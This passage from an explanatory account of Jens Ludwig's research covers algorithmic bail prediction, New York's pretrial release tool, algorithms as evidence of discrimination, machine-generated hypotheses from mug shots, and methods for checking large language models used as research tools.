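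The study's best-known figures come from a more ambitious simulation, in which the algorithm decides every case. If it jailed defendants at the same rate as the judges, it would reduce missed court dates by 24.8 percent. If missed dates were held constant, it would reduce the number of people in jail by 42.0 percent. The simulation releases some people whom judges jailed, so the researchers estimated their outcomes from those of similar defendants who went free. If judges jailed people for good reasons that are not in the records, the figures are too high. Kleinberg and colleagues found broadly similar results even under fairly extreme assumptions about such hidden reasons, but the comparison of lenient and strict judges is stronger evidence.

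They also found smaller gains in data on 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large urban counties, with either 18.8 percent less crime, this time including new arrests, or 24.5 percent fewer people in jail. In New York, even an ordinary regression did better than the judges, and machine learning made the improvement about a quarter larger. Much of the benefit therefore came from treating bail as a prediction problem.

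#### Why judges mispredict

The researchers then trained a second algorithm to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour. They used it to release defendants in order of how likely a judge was to release them, and the results were much better than those of the judges themselves. When a judge departed from the usual pattern, for example because of a mood or a defendant's appearance, the decision was usually worse. Ludwig also blames the gambler's fallacy. He told Simison that a judge who has just seen four high-risk defendants in a row tends to release the fifth, whatever that person's record. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, describe the task as very hard, even for experienced judges.

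#### Race

An algorithm that leaves out race can still affect racial groups differently, because a person's record can be closely related to race. In his talk, Ludwig said that 89 percent of the people in the city's jails were minorities and that a release rule built without regard to this could make the disparity slightly worse. The researchers found that a rule designed with the disparity in mind could reduce missed court dates, the jail population and the share of Black and Hispanic people in jail. The effect on racial disparity therefore depends on the designer's choice, and another city could buy an equally accurate tool and choose differently.

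### What else judges want, and what they do with advice

A judge who releases a risky defendant may have predicted the risk poorly or may have had a goal other than avoiding it. For example, a judge might release a woman who has missed court before because she is the only carer for two children. The judge may know the risk exactly and think it worth taking, yet the study would count the decision as a mistake.

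Kleinberg and colleagues call this the problem of omitted payoffs. They chose bail partly because the law gives judges such a narrow task, and they tested the two other aims they thought judges were most likely to have, racial fairness and the prevention of violence. An algorithm trained only on missed court dates also reduced every type of crime they examined. One trained on the most serious violence could cut murders, rapes and robberies by released defendants by 57.3 percent without jailing more people. The researchers do not extend the argument to sentencing, where judges also weigh deterrence, retribution and remorse.

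This answers the objection about violence better than the one about the carer. In separate work, Rambachan tested more generally whether judges' decisions could be explained by accurate predictions and a consistent weighing of harms and benefits. According to Courthouse News, he examined the same 758,027 decisions and found that those of at least 32 percent of the judges could not be explained this way. This supports the claim that many judges mispredict, though many others may not.

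The simulations also cannot show what judges will do with an algorithm's advice. Kleinberg and colleagues expected courts to use algorithms to assist judges, who might not follow the advice. Ludwig and Mullainathan addressed this problem in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (2021). People make predictable mistakes, but a badly designed algorithm can also do harm, and people often have information that it lacks, such as the arguments a judge hears in court. Ludwig's University of Chicago project on combining human and machine judgment starts from the bail study's finding that judges, on balance, reduce the value of the machine's predictions.

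Studies of risk assessments already in use have found a range of responses from judges. A risk assessment is a score or recommendation, computed from a person's record, that estimates the chance of a future event such as a missed court date. Kentucky judges were already receiving such scores when the state began, in June 2011, to recommend against money bail for defendants with low or moderate scores. Albright (2024) compared cases with and without the recommendation and found that it raised lenient decisions by 50 percent in marginal cases. The scores were not new, so better information cannot explain the change. Albright's explanation is that following official advice protects a judge from blame if a released defendant commits a violent crime.

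The effect may not last. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024) reports Megan Stevenson's finding that Kentucky's judges drifted back towards their old habits. It also cites a study by Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac of a tool in Virginia that judges often overruled, and that had no detectable overall effect on crime or jailing. So an accurate algorithm can achieve nothing if judges ignore it, and a recommendation can change their decisions without giving them new information.

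### New York's release tool

The New York mayor's criminal justice office asked Ludwig's Crime Lab to help update the city's risk assessment, which gave the lab a chance to give judges an algorithm. The existing assessment dated from 2003. The version used during the bail study was a six-item checklist, with questions such as whether the defendant had a telephone, a local address and someone who would come to court.

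The lab worked with the data firm Luminosity, the city's pretrial agency and ideas42, a behavioural science charity that Mullainathan co-founded. The two research teams analysed more than 1.6 million arrests from 2009 to 2015 to find what best predicted a return to court. The resulting tool is much simpler than the algorithm in the bail study. It gives points for eight factors and turns the total into a recommendation to the judge. The city's pretrial agency publishes the factors and the scoring formula so that people can check and challenge a score, according to the New York City Criminal Justice Agency's *Release Assessment*. The 25 and 42 percent figures are not results of this tool, though some accounts mistakenly credit New York's courts with using the bail study's AI.

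The designers set the new assessment to recommend as many releases as possible without raising the rate of missed court dates. Applied to the same recent cases, the 2003 assessment recommended release for 31.7 percent of Black defendants and 41.1 percent of white defendants. The new one recommended release for 83.9 percent of Black defendants and 83.5 percent of white defendants, nearly eliminating the racial gap in recommendations.

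Courts began using the tool in late 2019, shortly before a new state law ended bail for most misdemeanours and non-violent felonies on 1 January 2020. The timing makes the tool hard to evaluate, because a simple comparison of jailing before and after its introduction would mix its effect with those of the law and the pandemic, which followed within months. In early 2024 Ludwig and colleagues wrote that a formal evaluation was still in progress.

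Independent researchers at John Jay College have since examined how often judges follow the tool. Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* covers 251,917 arraignments from 2021 to 2023. The tool recommended release without bail or other conditions in 88 percent of cases. According to Davis Vanguard's *Judges in NYC Overrule Pretrial Release Recommendations, Study Finds* (2025), the figure was nearly 80 percent for felonies, but judges followed the recommendation only about half the time for non-violent felonies and less than a third of the time for violent ones.

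These figures are disappointing for a tool that ideas42 helped design with judges' habits in mind, but they do not measure the tool's effect. A judge who agreed with a recommendation might have released the defendant anyway, and one who usually overrules the tool might still jail fewer people than before. Davis Vanguard reports that the overrides led to unnecessary jailing, but selective labels make that hard to establish, because nobody saw what the jailed defendants would have done if released. The low agreement in violent cases suggests that judges were considering public safety, which the tool is not designed to predict.

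### What an algorithm is worth to a government

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan nevertheless used the New York tool as their main example when they asked in 2024 whether economists were giving algorithms too much attention. They measured value by the marginal value of public funds, a policy's benefit to its recipients divided by its net cost to government. Economists call this ratio infinite when a policy has benefits, even modest ones, and saves the government at least as much as it costs.

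For New York, Ludwig and colleagues started from the simulation in which an algorithm reduces jailing by about 40 percent. They assumed that judges using the tool would achieve a quarter of that reduction, or about 1,000 fewer jail stays a year. An average stay of 115 days at $1,500 a day costs $172,500, but a jail does not save the full average cost when one person leaves. They therefore counted only 20 percent of it, or $34,500 per stay, which gives an annual saving of $34.5 million. The tool cost $2.7 million according to news reports, and they raised this to $4 million to be cautious. The savings would exceed that cost even if the city had to rebuild the tool every year.

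They found infinite values in three other areas as well.

| Decision | Estimated gain to government | Cost of the algorithm | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail in New York | $34.5 million a year | About $4 million | Simulation and assumed response by judges |
| Workplace safety inspections | $209.3 million in extra tax | Probably under $10 million | Simulation of better-targeted inspections |
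| Heart-attack tests under Medicare | $4.8 billion a year | At most hundreds of millions | Simulation that assumes doctors comply |
| College course placement | $230 per student | $140 per student | Randomized trial |

Only the college result comes from a trial of an algorithm in use. The heart-test saving also depends on a stricter standard for when a test is worth its cost, which Medicare could adopt without any algorithm. The New York estimate is weakest in assuming that the tool would prevent 1,000 jail stays. Preventing about 116 would cover the tool's cost in a single year, so the conclusion would hold even if the assumption were far too generous. But if judges responded as they did in Virginia, the tool would save nothing.

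One reason to expect algorithms to do well by this measure is that governments often rank cases badly, so a better ranking can help even where an agency already spends heavily. Another is that software avoids the staffing problem that Becoming a Man met as it grew. But Ludwig and his colleagues picked their four examples themselves, and 19 of the 130 policies in a public library of these estimates also have infinite values. The researchers say it would be premature to claim that algorithms are better than other policies on average.

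They therefore ask governments and researchers to develop and test more algorithms before using them more widely. Researchers need to learn when people should overrule a prediction, how quickly a tool goes out of date, and whether it works in other places. A suburb could not justify spending $4 million on its own bail tool, but it might share one with a hundred other suburbs.

*Predicting Police Misconduct* (2024), which Ludwig wrote with Greg Stoddard and Dylan Fitzpatrick, found that the factors that best predicted misconduct among Chicago officers were also the best predictors in New York. This gives some reason to think cities could share prediction tools. But the algorithm did only modestly better than a simple count of each officer's past misconduct, so the improvement may not justify the cost.

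## Algorithms as evidence of discrimination and a source of hypotheses

The bail study compared an algorithm with judges to see which predicted better. Ludwig and his co-authors have also used algorithms to study how people decide, including whether they discriminate. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019), Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and the Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein argue that discrimination should be easier to prove when an algorithm is involved in a decision, provided the law requires the algorithm's owner to keep the right records.

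American law forbids two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people worse because of their race, sex or another protected characteristic. Disparate impact means using a rule that disadvantages a protected group more than others without an adequate reason, such as a running test that keeps women out of jobs that don't require running. Only some civil rights statutes forbid disparate impact, and the Constitution does not.

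Both are hard to prove against a human decision-maker. A manager may lie about why he rejected someone, or may not know. In an earlier experiment, Mullainathan and Marianne Bertrand sent employers in Boston and Chicago fictitious résumés that differed only in the applicant's name, and those with white-sounding names drew 50 percent more calls. This showed that employers discriminated on average, but not that a particular employer had rejected a particular applicant because of race. In 1987 the Supreme Court rejected a Black prisoner's statistical evidence about death sentences in Georgia because it did not prove discrimination in his own case. Comparing similar applicants seldom helps either, because a firm may have hired only 10 people for a job in five years and have 20 qualifications that could plausibly matter.

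### Changing what a hiring algorithm predicts

A hiring algorithm consists of two algorithms. The first, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the trainer, learns from the records of past employees and produces the second, the screener, which scores new applicants. People choose the outcome to predict, the information the trainer may use and the past cases it learns from. The screener follows mechanically from those choices. Nobody can work out what the screener will do by reading its code, but an investigator can run it, change an applicant's sex or schooling and see whether the score changes, which nobody can do with a manager.

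One of their examples is a police department that wants to hire good officers. It has to tell the trainer what "good" means, and some officers make many arrests while others get on well with the community. Suppose the department has two vacancies and four applicants, with these invented predictions:

| Applicant | Predicted arrests a year | Predicted community rating, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 40 | 5 |
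| Brian | 35 | 4 |
| Carla | 25 | 9 |
| Dana | 20 | 8 |

With the same applicants and records, the department hires Adam and Brian if the chosen outcome is arrests, and Carla and Dana if it is the community rating. If the women sue, the department may reply that it values arrests above everything else. Their lawyers can compare that claim with years of performance reviews and promotions. If the department rewarded community work in those decisions, its explanation looks like an excuse.

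The department could also train the algorithm to predict whom its managers would have hired, but then the algorithm would copy any bias in their past choices. Amazon reportedly dropped a recruiting tool in 2018 because it favoured men. Kleinberg and colleagues thought returning to purely human hiring was a poor response to such a discovery, because the tool may have learned its bias from the company's own recruiters. A company could instead retrain the algorithm on how well people did once hired.

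An appendix to the article shows how to divide up a gap in scores between two groups. Let D be the average gap between an advantaged and a disadvantaged group. Let f be applicants' true productivity, g the outcome the designer chose to stand for it, h the best estimate of g from the information collected, and t the score the trained algorithm gives. Then:

D(t) = D(f) + [D(g) − D(f)] + [D(h) − D(g)] + [D(t) − D(h)]

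Suppose a hiring algorithm scores men 12 points higher than women on average. If the gap is 2 points in true productivity, 8 in the chosen outcome and 11 in the best estimate, then the choice of outcome added 6 points, the choice of information 3 and the training 1. The other 2 points come from disadvantages that arose before anyone applied. Nobody observes true productivity, so a court could not calculate exactly how much came from those earlier disadvantages and how much from the choice of outcome. It could still see how the gap changes when the algorithm predicts a different outcome that the employer has measured.

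### Letting the algorithm use race or sex

Hiding race and sex from an algorithm as a safeguard can make discrimination worse. Suppose an algorithm predicts employees' sales from their managers' ratings, and the managers rate men fairly but give every woman the lowest rating. Without data on sex, the algorithm has to treat all the ratings alike, so it underestimates the women's sales. With that data, it can learn that the ratings predict sales for men but not for women, and ignore them for women.

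Kleinberg and colleagues tested the idea on a national survey of students who had been in eighth grade in 1988. Their sample had 4,274 white students and only 469 Black students, all of whom went on to four-year colleges. They simulated admissions in which 14 percent of the students admitted would earn a grade average below 2.75. Black students made up 7 percent of those admitted by an algorithm that ignored race and 19 percent of those admitted by one that used it. The share was higher because test scores and other high-school records predicted college grades differently for Black and white students. The law moved further from the researchers' position in 2023, when the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina, so an American college could hardly use such an algorithm now.

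*An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020), which Ludwig co-wrote, observed that most early research on algorithmic bias came from computer scientists and concentrated on how to design the algorithm. A longer paper that he wrote with the same group that year, *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, separates the prediction from the decision. It argues that a government that cares about equality should still train the most accurate algorithm it can, even on biased data, as long as the data contain some useful information. The government should pursue equality when it decides what to do with the scores, for example by setting different cut-offs. For private companies, which may want to discriminate, the paper recommends compulsory disclosure and no other limits on training. Also in 2020, Ludwig and his co-authors on the discrimination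 article restated their argument for a scientific audience in "Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors".

### Biased records, secret systems and access

The records an algorithm learns from may themselves be products of discrimination. Kleinberg and colleagues accept this but argue that an algorithm with access to race can sometimes correct for it. They imagine a city where Black and white residents commit crimes at the same rate but half of all arrests of Black residents are false. An algorithm without access to race would overestimate the chance that Black defendants will miss court. One with access would learn that an arrest is weaker evidence about a Black defendant and adjust its estimate.

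This answer depends on missed court dates being recorded correctly, as Ludwig and his coauthors assume they are. It fails if the algorithm predicts new arrests, because false arrests would then distort the outcome as well as the inputs. Selective labels cause a similar problem in hiring. If a manager dislikes very capable women and hires only the women who interviewed badly, the firm's records will make women look like worse workers than they are.

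Commercial secrecy is a second obstacle. Public agencies often buy algorithms from companies that refuse to reveal how they work, and then cannot afford to have them updated. Some systems, such as web search, also change so fast that their owners may not keep the versions an investigator would need. Kleinberg and colleagues propose a legal duty to store the training data and other components and make them available for examination. They admit this could be expensive, but point out that after the 2008 financial crisis Congress required firms to record every transaction in the $400 trillion swaps market. New York's release tool, with its published factors and scoring formula, shows that an agency can disclose a simple system without much difficulty.

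The stored records are less useful to a person whom an algorithm turns down, because they would mostly come out through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over evidence. A rejected applicant would first have to learn that an algorithm was involved, find a lawyer and pay an expert to rerun the training. Regulators or outside auditors could do this on applicants' behalf. Without them, the new evidence would mainly help people who can afford to sue. Ludwig and his co-authors warn that if algorithms go unregulated, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now.

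### Finding hypotheses in mug shots

Studies of discrimination usually test whether a suspected factor, such as race, affects decisions. An algorithm can also point to factors that nobody has thought of. Scientists have strict methods for testing hypotheses but mostly rely on intuition to come up with them. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) designed a more systematic procedure for generating hypotheses and tried it on judges' decisions to jail or release defendants in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina.

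They collected records and mug shots for 81,166 arrests between January 2017 and January 2020, of which about 51,000 were usable. They trained their algorithms on 22,696 cases and reported results for 9,604 others. They did not use the remaining 19,009 until a journal had accepted the article, so that they could not adjust their methods, even unintentionally, to suit those cases. The main findings were similar in those cases.

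#### How much the face explains

One algorithm used the defendant's charge, prior record, age and sex, and another used only the pixels of the mug shot. Both predicted whether the judge would jail the defendant, not how the defendant would behave in future. Ludwig and Mullainathan rightly call the idea that a face reveals future behaviour long discredited.

They measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen jailed defendant would have a higher score than a randomly chosen released one. Guessing gives 0.5. The two algorithms together reached 0.780 and the mug-shot algorithm alone reached 0.625, so the face accounted for 44.6 percent of the improvement over guessing:

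(0.625 − 0.5) / (0.780 − 0.5) = 0.446

By a second measure, the share of variation explained, the face accounted for 27.3 percent of what the algorithms could predict. These percentages can mislead, because most of what judges did was unpredictable. The two algorithms together explained only about 11 percent of the variation in judges' decisions, and the face alone explained about 3 percent.

Ludwig and Mullainathan tested whether the mug-shot algorithm was simply picking up sex, race or age. They paid online workers to rate the faces for skin tone and for four traits that psychologists had linked to people's judgments: attractiveness, competence, dominance and trustworthiness. Other workers saw pairs of defendants of the same sex and race and similar age, and earned money for guessing which one the judge was more likely to jail. Sex, race, age, the ratings and the guesses together explained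 22.3 percent of the variation in the algorithm's predictions, and sex accounted for most of that. Controlling for all of these factors weakened the link between its predictions and the judges' decisions by only about 11 percent.

Judges could have had good reason to consider a defendant's face if it revealed who was likely to be rearrested. For risk alone to explain the judges' behaviour, the algorithm's score would have had to be nearly twice as strongly related to rearrest as it was among released defendants. The relationship might have been stronger among jailed defendants, whose behaviour nobody could observe, but it would have had to be almost five times as strong to make up the difference. Ludwig and Mullainathan tentatively concluded that the judges were making a mistake.

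#### Naming what the algorithm found

An algorithm with millions of parameters cannot explain what it has detected in a face. Ludwig and Mullainathan therefore had people work it out in four steps:

1. A second model generated artificial mug shots and altered each one to raise or lower the predicted chance of jail, while changing as little else as possible. Two real mug shots would have differed in too many irrelevant ways.
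2. Online participants looked at pairs of these images and guessed which face had the higher predicted chance. They began only slightly better than chance, but with feedback and payment they reached nearly 70 percent.
3. The participants described the difference in their own words, and a sizable share of them named the same feature.
4. Other participants rated real mug shots for that feature, and the researchers checked the ratings against the algorithm's predictions and the judges' decisions.

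The first feature was how well-groomed the person looked. Ludwig and Mullainathan then repeated the procedure with images that did not differ in grooming, and participants named a second feature, a heavier (wider, rounder or puffier) face. Judges were more likely to release defendants who looked well-groomed or had heavier faces. These differences in the likelihood of release were larger than the difference between people arrested for violent and non-violent offences.

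| Comparison | Difference in share jailed, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Arrested for a violent rather than a non-violent offence | 4.8 |
| Least rather than most well-groomed quarter | 5.5 |
| Least rather than most heavy-faced quarter | 7.0 |
| Men rather than women | 10.2 |
| Highest rather than lowest quarter of the mug-shot algorithm's predictions | 20.4 |

To avoid reading their own theories into the images, the researchers had outsiders name the features. The features surprised staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society, who see these decisions regularly. Their surprise makes the features better candidates for new hypotheses than most patterns in court data.

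The procedure does not show that grooming or a heavy face causes a judge to release anyone. A well-groomed defendant may also have a better lawyer or relatives in the courtroom, and the judge may be responding to them. Ludwig and Mullainathan found that the features did not appear to be stand-ins for drug use, mental illness or poverty. They also ran an experiment in which people played the judge and saw case files with randomly altered faces. Participants were more likely to jail defendants who looked less well-groomed or less heavy-faced. Because the alterations were random, this is good evidence about the participants, but they were not judges and nobody's liberty depended on their answers. A court could test the effect of grooming by letting randomly chosen defendants wash and shave before their hearings.

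The procedure also needs people who can recognise and name what changed, so it cannot produce a concept nobody has yet. It could still be useful outside the courts, for example for studying which features of an X-ray lead doctors to the wrong diagnosis.

### When researchers can rely on a language model

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, seem to offer a quicker source of both predictions and hypotheses, because a researcher can just ask one. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan posted a guide to using them in December 2024 and revised it a year later. The revised version, *Large Language Models* (2025), sets out what must be true for a researcher to trust the output, which depends on whether the model is predicting an outcome or measuring something in a text. It does not try to explain how the models work, because that changes too quickly.

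#### Predicting which bills will pass

A model may appear to predict an event when it is really remembering it. Ludwig and colleagues call this training leakage, and measure it for each text by comparing two probabilities:

P(in the training data, given that it is in the test) / P(in the training data) − 1

The result is zero when texts in the test are just as likely as other texts to have been in the model's training data. If they are more likely, and the model does better on texts it has seen, the test will overstate the model's ability.

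They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o short descriptions of 10,000 bills introduced in Congress between 1973 and 2016 and asked whether each had passed. It was right 91.2 percent of the time for the House and 92.5 percent for the Senate. Answering "no" every time would have scored higher, because only 7.4 percent of the bills passed the House and 6.0 percent the Senate. GPT-4o identified only about a fifth of the bills that passed. Its accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the bills were in its training data.

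In a second, more convincing test, Ludwig and colleagues gave GPT-4o the first half of each description and asked for the rest. It completed 344 of them word for word. Some bills have such standard wording that a model might guess the ending, but others were long and specific. When told to ignore information from after the bill's introduction, GPT-4o still completed 330 exactly. In another study they cite, a model asked to name risks from company earnings calls in the autumn of 2019 mentioned Covid-19 in more than a quarter of cases.

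The safest remedy is to use a fixed, published version of a model and test it only on documents written after that version was published. Confidential documents that never reached the internet can also work. A random sample from an archive gives a fair estimate of the model's accuracy on that archive, including the parts it has memorised, but the model may be less accurate on next year's bills.

#### Measuring what bills are about

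Researchers also use language models to classify texts, for instance to test whether Democrats sponsor more health bills than Republicans do. The model's mistakes may differ between the two parties, which would bias the comparison. Suppose it labels 14 percent of Democrats' bills and 11 percent of Republicans' bills as health bills, a gap of 3 points. A person then reads a random sample and finds that the model's figure is 2 points too high for Democrats and 1 point too high for Republicans. The model's mistakes account for 1 point of the gap, so the corrected gap is 2 points.

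Ludwig and colleagues found that uncorrected results could depend heavily on the researcher's choice of model and wording of the question. For bills about government operations, some combinations of model and wording implied that Democrats sponsored relatively more of them, and others that they sponsored fewer. A researcher who wanted a particular result could keep rewording the question until they got it.

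They then tested the correction on bills that trained people had already sorted by topic. In each of 1,000 simulations, they drew 5,000 bills, had a model label them all and used the human labels for only 250. A 95 percent confidence interval should contain the true answer 95 percent of the time. Without the correction, the intervals from GPT-5-nano, a small and cheap model, typically did so 78 percent of the time, and in the worst cases less than 40 percent. With the correction, the typical figure was 93 percent for all four models. The corrected estimates were also more precise than estimates from the 250 human labels alone, so the model's labels added useful information despite their errors. Results were similar with only 125 human labels.

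Newer models probably make fewer mistakes than these four, but a researcher still has to check a sample to know how many. Studies that use language models in place of human survey respondents likewise need answers from at least some real people. Leakage is again a concern when a researcher asks a model for new hypotheses, because the model may be repeating an idea from an article in its training data.

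Ludwig has taken a similar view in his recent public statements on AI. In the December 2025 guide, he and his co-authors wrote that a model's labels "amplify" human measurements rather than replace them. The Bike Shop likewise aims to improve officials' own decisions. Ludwig does not appear to have taken a public position on the wider risks of advanced AI.
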